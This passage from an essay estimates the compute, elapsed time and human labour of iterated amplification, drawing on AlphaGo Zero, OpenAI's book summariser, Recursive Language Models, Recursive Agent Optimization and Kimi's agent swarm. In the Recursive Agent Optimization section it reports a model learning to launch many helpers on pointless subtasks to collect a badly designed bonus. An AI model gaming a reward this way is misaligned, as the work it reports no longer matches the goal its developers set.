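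After 1,160 rounds of distillation, the Go program still needed its search to play at a superhuman level, and each move in a real game took 1,600 evaluations. Cotra expected an amplified model to need no more resources to run than a conventional one. Meeting that expectation in Go would have meant playing without the search, which made the program much weaker. Distillation did turn a network that began with random moves into a strong player, but one pass through the network apparently can't reproduce everything the search does.

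The later rounds also added much less than the early ones. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's previous best version, after 21 days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It rose from random play to Master's rating of 4,858 in that time, then gained only some 330 points in the remaining 19 days, or about 550 rounds at a steady pace.

AlphaProof applies a similar loop to mathematics. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, and trains on the proofs it finds. DeepMind reports that the main reinforcement-learning run took roughly 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs for 20 days. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system also spent two to three days on each problem it solved, training on variants of that problem. As in Go, the trained network needed a lot of extra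 compute when used to reach its best results.

### The dispute over the analogy

In October 2017, Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for amplification. He thought developers could use the same arrangement outside games if they replaced tree search with something that made a system more capable while preserving its aims, such as letting it think for longer or split a question into pieces. Tree search was unsuitable because using it to pursue a simple goal in the real world wouldn't keep the system aligned with what people want.

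Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered in a March 2018 critique that people understand tree search. Its intermediate results can be used for further searching, so a network that learns the result of a short search can stand in for part of a longer one. The rules of Go also determine who won, which keeps the whole process aimed at winning.

Yudkowsky then imagined a case without those advantages. Suppose a network plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, continues from there for another 200 steps, trains again, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving, this procedure can't get past that limit. The network gets no outside signal of whether its play is getting better or worse. He thinks amplification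 has the same problem and can only work if the thing being amplified would become very smart if it ran for long enough.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. Yudkowsky doubted this for people who each work for a single day. He asked how a group who start with arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening would ever invent an advanced optimisation method for neural networks, unless they were blindly following a program none of them understood. Christiano thought the real disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

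In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the key difference between their method and this family of game-playing systems is the lack of an external objective. In amplification, a good answer is defined only implicitly, by how the person splits the question and combines the subanswers.

This difference affects the cost as well as the safety case. AlphaGo Zero could test whether a round had helped with little extra compute. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. A new version came every 1,000 training batches, so the tests added about 1.2 million games, or 4%, to the 29 million self-play games. Amplification has no wins to count, so a similar test needs people or more model calls to judge the answers. The FLOP arithmetic from Go applies reasonably well to amplification, but the figure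 of 1,160 rounds does not, because the results of real games kept correcting the network throughout training.

Even when a game has a clear winner, the network may not learn everything the search could teach it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Zhou and Riis on games such as Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. The best move in Nim depends on a simple mathematical property of all the heaps together, which is hard to discover from self-play. Zhou and Riis argue that agents trained by self-play can become champions without becoming true experts. If the same holds for amplification, improvement could level off well short of the best possible answers, and the improvement curve alone wouldn't reveal the shortfall.

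### Summarising books

OpenAI used a form of recursive training to teach GPT-3 models with up to 175 billion parameters to summarise whole novels, a task with no simple external score (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A fixed program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model summaries. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model to write summaries that people were predicted to prefer.

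A typical tree had a depth of 3, with about 200 passages at the bottom and 20 groups above them. Two or three further groups and the final summary bring the total to about 224 calls. A regular tree with the same depth and 200 leaves has a branching factor of 5.8, and the formula for a full tree gives 241 calls. This estimate is close enough for budgeting, although the real tree branched much more at the bottom than at the top.

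The amplification factor was surprisingly low. A whole tree used less than four times the compute of reading the book once, because most of its calls read different parts of the book. The model could take in at most 2,048 tokens per call, so a tree processed no more than about 460,000 tokens, or $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP with the largest model. Reading the book once from start to finish would take about 120,000 tokens.

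Training also took little compute. A reinforcement-learning run had up to 200,000 episodes of one summary each. If every episode used the full 2,048 tokens, at 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a run of that length would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.2% of the roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to pretrain GPT-3. Repeated training passes and the reward model could multiply this several times, but the total would still be near 1%.

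Human time was the scarcer resource. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, compared with 10 to 15 minutes for one of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data without decomposition would have taken more than 50 times as much labeller time per example. In the time it took to collect 100,000 examples and comparisons, labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books. At 13 hours each, that is about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work for one person.

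A model trained only on the *first subtree*, which consists of summarising the first 10 to 13 passages and combining those summaries, summarised whole books about as well as one trained on the full tree. Training this way saves compute as well as labelling, since preparing a training example near the bottom of the tree takes about a dozen model calls, while one at the top needs summaries from more than 200. This is the most encouraging result for amplification, because generalisation of this kind would let it train on a small part of a very large tree.

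But the tasks in this tree were all alike. Summarising a set of summaries is close to summarising a passage, whereas a transit planner's subquestions about cost and safety may have little in common. The comparison also somewhat favours training on the first subtree, because full-tree training had problems. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected poor input summaries, a bad mix of tasks and a lack of tuning, which they had skipped because of the compute it needed. They also couldn't rule out a bug.

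Errors accumulated from one level of the tree to the next. Labellers rated the full-book summaries lower than the summaries from any of the separate tasks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model mistook a request for the heroine's hand in a dance for a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes the meaning clear, but the model had seen only the passage. The best model's average score was well below the human average, though more than 5% of its summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did.

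Wu and colleagues never distilled a tree into one call. They considered training a single model to go from book to summary, but it would have had to take in a whole book at once. They also expected it to save little compute when running the finished system, because most of the compute went into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree. Distillation saves a lot of compute when the subquestions involve long reasoning that a model can learn to skip, but little when most of the work is reading.

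### Recursive Language Models

Newer systems let the model decide how to split a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long document as a variable in a Python session instead of placing it in the model's context. The model writes code to look at parts of the document and can call a model on any piece of it, including in a loop over thousands of lines. With a depth limit of 0, the model can only write code; at 1, it can also call an ordinary model; and at higher limits, the called model gets its own Python session and can make further calls.

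Zhang and colleagues tested limits from 0 to 3 on a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. They ran it with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, and separately with Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active.

| Depth limit | GPT-5: score | GPT-5: cost per task | Qwen3-Coder: score | Qwen3-Coder: cost per task |
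|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | $0.69 | 17.3 | $1.77 |
| 1 | 58.0 | $0.33 | 23.1 | $1.02 |
| 2 | 65.5 | $0.33 | 19.0 | $1.61 |
| 3 | 76.0 | $0.39 | 21.1 | $1.67 |

GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 at $0.16 per task. Raising the recursive system's depth limit from 1 to 3 increased its cost by less than a fifth, whereas the cost of a regular ten-way tree would have grown about a hundredfold. The higher limit allowed deeper calls without requiring them, and the model mostly made them where they helped. The formula for a regular tree therefore gives an upper bound on cost when the model chooses its own splits, and perhaps a very loose one.

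On documents with 6 to 11 million tokens, the recursive system cost $0.99 on average because it searched for the relevant parts first. Zhang and colleagues calculate that feeding all the text to GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75.

Depth helped the weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, less. On a related task where the work grows in proportion to the list's length, its score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 32 at depth 3. On questions about computer code, it fell from 56 to 44, though it rose on the very long documents. Zhang and colleagues trace the losses to errors in the code the model wrote, which spread through the sub-calls. The simple calculation predicts this compounding of errors, which suggests that a model has to reach a certain reliability before more levels are worth adding.

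The cost per task also varied widely. For GPT-5 at depth 2, the proportional task cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25. At depth 1, a typical run cost less than a plain GPT-5 call, but a few runs that had difficulty reaching an answer raised the average above the cost of a plain call. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of sub-calls on basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. A training budget based on the cost of a typical run would therefore be too low.

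How well the model splits a problem can matter more than whether it splits it. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and the recursive version solved 50.6%. But on the mathematics problems in that set, recursion reduced the score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers supplied hints about how to decompose the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%. Amplification relies on the human planner for this kind of help, which, judging by these figures, could substitute for a lot of compute.

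Almost all of these results come from models that were not specially trained for recursion. Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model for recursion, using about 1,000 recorded attempts by Qwen3-Coder. The training took 48 hours on one H100 GPU (or the equivalent), which is at most about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, and improved the model's scores by a median of 28%.

Producing the training data probably cost more than the training. The researchers collected 2,250 attempts and filtered out more than half. Qwen3-Coder's attempts on the test tasks cost about $0.85 on average at depth 1, so 2,250 of them would cost around $1,900, compared with about $100 for the training GPU at $2 per hour. The true data cost is lower because the small model handled the sub-calls during collection, but it would have to be about 20 times lower to match the cost of training. This case is also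 much easier than amplification because the teacher was a far stronger model that already existed.

### Recursive Agent Optimization

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the whole tree together. The same model runs at every node and can do its task itself or pass parts of it to new copies. Each copy receives a reward for completing its own task, and the researchers can add a bonus that depends on how often the copies it delegates to succeed.

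The models trained on a crafting game and on web research had 4 billion parameters, and the one trained on questions about very long transcripts had 30 billion (3 billion active). All three tasks had an external reward. A program could check every item in the crafting game, while the other two tasks had known final answers, and GPT-5-mini judged the subtasks. The results are therefore evidence about learning to use a team when something outside it can grade the work.

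In the crafting game, the agents trained only on problems of medium difficulty, with task trees capped at a depth of 6. In testing, they used trees up to 10 levels deep and solved 88% of the hard problems, compared with 20% for an agent trained to work alone. Like the book summariser, they had learned a way of splitting tasks that also worked for larger trees than those in training.

Grading subtasks contributed a good deal to this. In a shorter experiment on the same game, the model reached 89% when each copy received a reward for its own subtask, and 79% when all the copies shared the reward for the final result. The design of the bonus also affected the compute. When the bonus depended on the number of successful helpers instead of their success rate, the model learned to launch many helpers on easy, pointless subtasks. Training steps took longer and longer, and the success rate collapsed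 after 40 steps.

To compare recursion with other uses of the same compute, Gandhi and colleagues let the lone agent try each transcript question up to 25 times and kept its best attempt. They counted agent steps, each one turn of writing and running code. The recursive agent scored 0.320 in about 60 steps, while the best of 25 attempts scored 0.291 in 197. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as 3.3 times less compute, which is the ratio of the steps. The lone agent had an unrealistic advantage, because the comparison assumed a perfect judge to pick its best attempt.

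The recursive agent processed about 325,000 tokens per question. The lone agent processed about 15,000 per attempt, or 378,000 for 25 attempts, which is a similar total. Most of these tokens were text that an agent had already read and could reuse with little extra compute. Without them, the recursive agent processed about 81,000 tokens and the 25 attempts about 35,000, so recursion used more than twice as many. These counts cover only questions on which both agents got a nonzero score, and they leave out the compute used to attend to stored text. Recursion still scored better with compute of the same order, but the claimed saving depends on what counts as compute.

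The same counts give measured values of something close to $A$ for these teams, relative to the lone agent.

| Task | All tokens | Without reused text |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting, hard problems | 0.14 | about 10 |
| Questions on long transcripts | 22 | about 60 |
| Web research | 28 | about 36 |

The first row changes so much because a lone agent on a long task rereads its growing history at every step, while each helper starts with a short history. A perfect cache eliminates nearly all of the lone agent's rereading. The last column is the better guide for a FLOP estimate. These small teams fall between 10 and 60 in that column, closer to the 11 calls of the twelve-round example than to Christiano's 1,000.

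Gandhi and colleagues also report that recursive agents learn faster, but they measure this in training steps. On web research, the recursive agent was more than 8 percentage points ahead after 75 steps. Each step used 16 tasks with eight attempts at each, so each agent made 9,600 attempts at full tasks. If the attempts were as long as those in testing, the recursive agent's training took roughly $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, about 36 times as much as the lone agent's. The experiment doesn't show what the lone agent would have achieved with 36 times the training compute. On the transcripts, the lone agent was also limited to 32,000 tokens during training, so it couldn't read a full document and learned to search for keywords instead.

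Recursion saved time only when the subtasks could run in parallel. In the crafting game, where 84% of the helpers ran concurrently, the recursive agent finished hard problems 2.5 times faster than the lone agent. In web research, each search depended on the one before, so only 1.6% of the helpers ran concurrently, and the recursive agent was 18 times slower.

Gandhi and colleagues leave open how to train such agents when complete trees take too much compute to run inside the training loop. Amplification, which runs only one level per round, is one proposed solution, but Gandhi and colleagues' experiments didn't test it, because the finished agent still runs the tree for every new task.

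## Estimating elapsed time

More chips shorten a job only if the work can be divided among them. Much of amplification's work can be, since ten subquestions about a transit plan can go to ten copies of the model at once. But the planner can't combine the answers until the copies have produced them, and the second round can't start until the first has produced a better model. Two training plans that use the same total FLOP can therefore take very different amounts of time.

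### Two limits on generation

If generation and training take turns, the elapsed time for $n$ rounds is

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i + t_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the time the team needs to produce its answers in round $i$, and $t_i$ is the time needed to train on them. If separate groups of chips do the two jobs at once, each round takes only as long as the slower job, and $g_i + t_i$ becomes $\max(g_i, t_i)$. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, use a similar sum for reinforcement learning, with extra terms for scoring the rollouts and for copying the updated parameters to the chips that generate the next batch.

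Generation can't finish before the cluster has done all the arithmetic, or before it has worked through the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. So

$$g \ge \max\left(\frac{F}{S},\ \frac{\ell}{v}\right),$$

where $F$ is the FLOP needed for generation, $S$ the cluster's usable FLOP per second, $\ell$ the number of tokens on the critical path and $v$ the number of tokens per second that one copy of the model can write.

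Suppose $S$ is $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second, roughly what 50,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs deliver at 40% of their peak speed. Generating $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of answers then takes $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours, and $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP takes about 116 days. A cluster twice as large would halve both times. A chain of one million tokens at 100 tokens per second takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, on a cluster of any size.

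The cluster can do $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in those 2.8 hours. For the model with 100 billion active parameters from the earlier examples, that is enough to generate $10^{12}$ tokens, or one million chains of a million tokens each. The length of the chain determines how long a round takes if the round needs fewer chains, in which case some chips sit idle, and the total arithmetic determines it if the round needs more.

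The table applies both limits to that model. Except in the last row, each call has 1,000 tokens.

| Work to generate | Time for the arithmetic | Time for the critical path |
|---|---|---|
| One round of the twelve-round example: 10 million questions, ten subquestions asked at once | 18 minutes | 20 seconds |
| The same round, with subquestions asked one at a time | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| One answer from the full ten-way tree of depth 12 | 129 days | about 2 minutes |
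| 10,000 answers, each a chain of one million tokens | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The full tree has over a trillion calls but only 13 levels, so its critical path is very short if every planner asks all her subquestions at once. If each planner waits for one answer before asking the next question, no calls can run in parallel, and one answer from the full tree takes more than 350,000 years. Distillation removes this delay and most of the compute, because each subquestion in an amplification round takes one call instead of a whole subtree. A planner who asks one question at a time then waits for only ten calls.

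The times for successive rounds add up, as they do for levels. If every round has a critical path of 2.8 hours, twelve rounds take at least 33 hours. At that rate, the roughly 1,160 rounds in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run would take at least 134 days.

### Why generation is slower than its FLOP suggest

An estimate of under five hours for the twelve-round example is too low, because chips work much less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. That estimate assumes each training step takes five minutes per round.

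In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts can take much longer than the FLOP count implies. Writing a rollout takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token and training on it takes 6, so by FLOP count generation should take about a quarter of the time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured three training workloads, including one for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Kimi K2 workload spent 87% of each iteration generating rollouts, 10% training and 3% updating the copies of the model used for generation. Relative to training, generation was therefore about 26 times slower than the FLOP count implies. For a 72-billion-parameter vision model, which spent 63% of its time on generation and 31% on training, the factor was about 6.

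The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on how much the model writes. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. They also cite other studies with figures from about 70% to over 90%. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were capped at 16,000 tokens. With a cap of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%.

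Generating text is slow partly because a chip has to reload the model's parameters, along with stored data about the text so far, for each new token. This loading takes longer than the arithmetic. According to *SortedRL* (2026), a single generation step for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

The other part is waiting for the slowest rollouts to finish. In one run of a 7-billion-parameter model in *EfficientRollout* (2026), 99% of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds but the whole batch took about 88, so two-thirds of the time was spent waiting for the last 1%. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that finishing the last few very long answers, eight at most, took 30% to 80% of generation time. Agents that use tools have the same problem because some tool calls take much longer than others. On a coding task in *Heddle* (2026), the slowest rollout took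 more than four times as long as the median one.

If the cluster achieves $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second in training, and generation is 6 to 26 times less efficient, the 28-hour job takes 7 to 30 days and the 116-day job takes two to eight years. The twelve-round example still takes only one to four days.

These factors are probably too pessimistic for a team that makes many short calls. Short calls need less memory, so each chip can run more of them at once. Amplification in separate rounds also waits less often for the slowest answers. If those answers delay each batch by 58 seconds, as in the *EfficientRollout* example, a reinforcement-learning run with 1,000 updates loses about 16 hours, while twelve rounds of amplification lose about 12 minutes. Each planner still has to wait for its slowest helper, but the chips can work on other planners' questions in the meantime.

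Better scheduling recovers some of the lost time without changing what the model learns. Qin and colleagues use the first answer to a prompt to predict how long the other answers to that prompt will be, then start the long ones early and move work between chips as they become free. Together with a faster method of producing tokens, this raised generation throughput by 44% to 104%. In a test with a 16,000-token cap, *TAILROLL* (2026) reports that its scheduler cut generation time per step by 34%, from 1,946 to 1,287 seconds. The whole step, which includes phases the scheduler doesn't speed up, shrank by 22%, from 3,135 to 2,447 seconds.

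### Overlapping generation and training

Christiano and colleagues avoided the alternation in 2018 by running four processes in parallel: recording the expert's decisions, training the model that imitates the expert, generating answers and training the main model.

This kept the extra computation from adding to the elapsed time, but it needed extra hardware. On a fixed cluster, overlapping two phases saves no time if each already keeps every chip busy. In the twelve-round example, generation takes 1,100 seconds of each round and training takes 300 if each has the whole cluster. To run both at once, a developer could give 79% of the chips to generation and 21% to training. Each phase would then take 1,400 seconds, the same as the total for running them in turn. Overlap helps when chips would otherwise sit idle waiting for stragglers or a long chain of reasoning to finish.

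In reinforcement learning, chips spend a lot of time waiting, which *asynchronous* training can reduce. Some chips keep generating rollouts with a slightly old copy of the model while others update it. Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77-fold increase in throughput for a system called AReaL, and steps 10.7 times faster for another, LlamaRL, with a 405-billion-parameter model whose rollouts lag one step behind.

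Asynchronous training uses stale data, so the model learns from attempts that its current version might not make. Short answers can also dominate the early batches because they finish first. Qin and colleagues write that this can lower final performance and make faults harder to trace, and that many practitioners still prefer synchronous training. Higher throughput also doesn't guarantee that the model reaches a given quality sooner. Of 80 methods in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues, only 12 reportedly both speed up rollouts and reduce the number the model needs.

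Imitative amplification should tolerate delay better than reinforcement learning, because a good answer from the team remains a good training example after the model has changed. The main drawback is that an older team gives somewhat worse answers than the current one could. Approval-based amplification trains the model on its own scored attempts, so it has the same problem with stale data as ordinary reinforcement learning.

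Overlap is also limited when the rounds are separate. If the round-four model generates answers for round six, those are effectively extra answers for round five. They may be useful, but they don't add another level to the tree that one call can replace.

### Wider trees and faster teams

When the critical path sets the time, a developer can replace some of the sequential work with parallel work. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, test a method called Parallel-Distill-Refine. The model writes several drafts at once, condenses them into a short summary or selection, and uses that to write the next set of drafts, until a last step produces one answer. (The "distill" here means shortening text, and involves no training.)

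On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.4% after revising a single answer for 17 rounds, which took 442,000 tokens generated in sequence. With Parallel-Distill-Refine, it scored 90.6% using the same total number of tokens, but only 172,000 of them had to be generated in sequence. At 100 tokens per second, that reduces the time from about 74 minutes to 29.

The real saving would be somewhat smaller, because the 172,000 tokens leave out drafts that the model discarded, and the next step may have to wait for the slowest of them. Across all the settings tested, repeated revision gave the best accuracy for a given total number of tokens, because it discards no drafts. Madaan and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply when they allowed only wrong drafts into the summary.

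Decomposition trees allow a similar trade-off. A ten-way tree of depth 6 and a hundred-way tree of depth 3 both have a million leaves, but the first needs six rounds of amplification and the second needs three. If the critical path sets the time of each round, the wide tree takes about half as long. However, each training target takes 101 calls with the wide tree and 11 with the narrow one. With the same number of questions in every round, the wide tree uses 4.6 times as many calls in total, and generating the answers takes 4.6 times as long if the cluster's throughput sets the time. The planner also has to find a hundred useful subquestions and read all the answers.

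Developers can also train a model to organise its helpers so that they finish sooner. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on Kimi K2's successor, describes an "agent swarm" in which a main agent creates subagents and gives them parts of a task. Training updates only the main agent. It limits the number of *critical steps* in an attempt, which for $T$ stages is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m_t + \max_i s_{t,i}\right),$$

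where $m_t$ is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage $t$, usually 1, and $s_{t,i}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$.

Suppose the main agent launches ten subagents, nine of which take 20 steps while the tenth takes 60. The stage has 61 critical steps. If the main agent had split the long job among three subagents with 20 steps each, the stage would have had 21 critical steps and the same 241 steps of total work. Splitting only the nine short jobs would have left the stage at 61 critical steps.

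The Kimi team also had to stop the main agent from doing everything itself and from launching pointless subagents. They added one reward for creating subagents and another for subagents that finish their tasks, then reduced both to zero over the course of training. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The single agent's running time roughly quadrupled as the target score rose from 30% to 70%, and the swarm reached 70% faster than the single agent reached 30%. Kimi also reports that the swarm reduced running time by 80% in internal evaluations.

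*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Kimi has published too little about the data and training for others to reproduce these results. On a separate benchmark, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the largest share of its work in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly less in parallel. The time saved depended on whether the main agent avoided repeated work and unnecessary waiting. Gandhi and colleagues got their 2.5-fold speed-up only on a task whose parts could run at the same time.

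A swarm helps a user waiting for one answer much more than it helps a training round. With ten million questions to answer, the cluster is busy anyway, so answering each one sooner doesn't shorten the round unless the swarm also uses fewer FLOP. A limit on critical steps doesn't encourage using fewer FLOP, because extra subagents that run in parallel don't count towards it.

### Slow tasks and human answers

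Some subquestions take time that no amount of compute can shorten. A team designing software may have to run a long test, and a team doing science may have to wait for an experiment. If each round includes a three-day wait, twelve rounds take at least 36 days. If the planner needs the result of one experiment before designing the next, the waits within a round also add up.

Slow tasks also delay reinforcement learning, possibly more than they delay amplification. If each task lasts an hour, 1,000 synchronous updates take at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, while twelve rounds of amplification with one such task on each round's critical path take at least 12 hours. Asynchronous training can avoid much of this delay, but it trains on data from earlier versions of the model.

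Amplification has a clear advantage in elapsed time for the longest tasks. Training can use a planner's verdict on a transit system instead of waiting ten years to see how the system turns out, though the verdict may be wrong.

The human planner also slows training. A model that imitates her makes most of her decisions, but it has to keep learning from her throughout training because the subanswers she responds to change as the main model improves. Suppose she takes five minutes per decision and asks ten subquestions one at a time before giving the final answer. Those 11 decisions take 55 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for the model calls. Hiring more planners doesn't shorten this sequence.

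When a project needs many human decisions, the elapsed time also depends on the number of planners. The most that any of the 2018 tasks needed was 24,000 decisions, or 2,000 per round if spread evenly over twelve rounds. A hundred planners would need about 100 minutes per round. A realistic project might need a hundred times as many decisions, which would take a thousand planners about 17 hours per round, or roughly five weeks of full-time work in total. The developer can keep the chips busy by continuing training while people work, as in 2018, but the imitation of the planner then lags behind the current model.

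### How long frontier training runs last

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models. Among notable models of all kinds since 2010, it finds slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of resources. If current trends continue, it expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

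The nine-month figure comes from the cost of starting too early. A developer who waits can use better chips and algorithms, but has less time before the release date. If technology improves at a continuous rate $g$ per year, a run of $L$ years that ends on a fixed date achieves effective compute in proportion to

$$L\,e^{-gL},$$

which is largest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. This makes $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.4$ and $L$ about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* got a similar 9.1 months in an earlier scenario that counted growth in hardware performance and in spending, and about 3.6 years when it counted hardware alone.

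Under the formula, a run twice as long as the best length still achieves about 74% of the maximum effective compute, so a developer could accept a late finish if the extra months produced something valuable.

Unlike in a single long run, a developer using amplification can move to newer chips and adopt better training methods between rounds. But if each round continues from the previous model's parameters, the model's basic design stays as it was when pretraining began, so pretraining and all the rounds together have to fit within the 8.6-month limit. Twelve one-week rounds would use about a third of that time.

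Epoch AI suggests that developers could respond to the limit by training on more chips. For amplification, that would help if the rounds consist mostly of short calls to many copies of the model, but it would do little if long chains of reasoning, experiments or human decisions take up most of the time.

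## What pretraining followed by reinforcement learning costs

The overhead of amplification is a fraction of the baseline's compute, so an estimate of the overhead can't be more accurate than the estimate of the baseline. The baseline has also changed a lot since 2024. Developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning, and much of that money pays for running the model, which also accounts for most of amplification's compute.

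### Total training compute

The usual estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 25 times as much, and lists it as the largest known training run. Its predecessor, Grok 3, was the first model Epoch AI estimated to have used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

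There seems to be no public estimate of the training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Another year of fivefold growth after Grok 4 would give $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, but that could be far off, because better models don't always use more compute.

An open model shows how far off. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its pretraining took

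$$6 \times 4.2 \times 10^{10} \times 3 \times 10^{13} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

less than half the estimate for GPT-4. (This leaves out a later stage of training on agent tasks and long documents.) Xiaomi reports that the finished model scores 71.9 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 74.0 for Claude Opus 5. The gap is wider elsewhere, such as 34.9 against 49.0 on a test of work in a computer terminal. Depending on how strictly one defines the frontier, the baseline could be anywhere from about $10^{25}$ FLOP to more than $10^{27}$.

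OpenAI's GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in *post-training*, which covers everything after pretraining and now consists largely of reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining by doing more post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, \$20 million of pretraining and \$2 million of the new post-training match \$200 million of pretraining and \$2 million of the old kind. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

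OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because that would have needed more experiments, more training tasks and more time, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

Developers can't repeat a saving like this for long. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would match pretraining in eight months, and any large increase after that would greatly increase the total. Epoch AI therefore expected total compute to start growing again, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5. There seems to be no public figure to check this against.

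More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

These figures cover only the final training run, which is one part of developing a model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. A developer who switched to amplification would have to repeat many such experiments for a method with no track record at this scale, and an overhead calculated from the final run would not include them.

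### What a reinforcement-learning run pays for

In the usual method, the model writes a group of attempts, often 16, at each task, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The compute goes to writing the attempts, scoring them and updating the model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives unusually complete figures. The first model it describes, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 16 attempts, or rollouts, at each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. Rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens for most of the run and twice that at the end. Training took 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of \$2 per GPU-hour, that cost \$202,000, or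 less than four cents per rollout. R1 itself took another 46,000 GPU-hours, for a total of \$294,000.

Xiaomi's run two years later was much larger. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 rollouts. Most were long jobs in which the model wrote code, ran tools and read the results, so the average rollout had 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a step with 3.2 billion tokens takes about $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Reinforcement learning cost \$2.6 million for the Pro model and \$0.9 million for the smaller Flash model. The Pro run had at least 30 steps, so the average rollout cost at most about \$3.50, up to 90 times the cost of an R1-Zero rollout.

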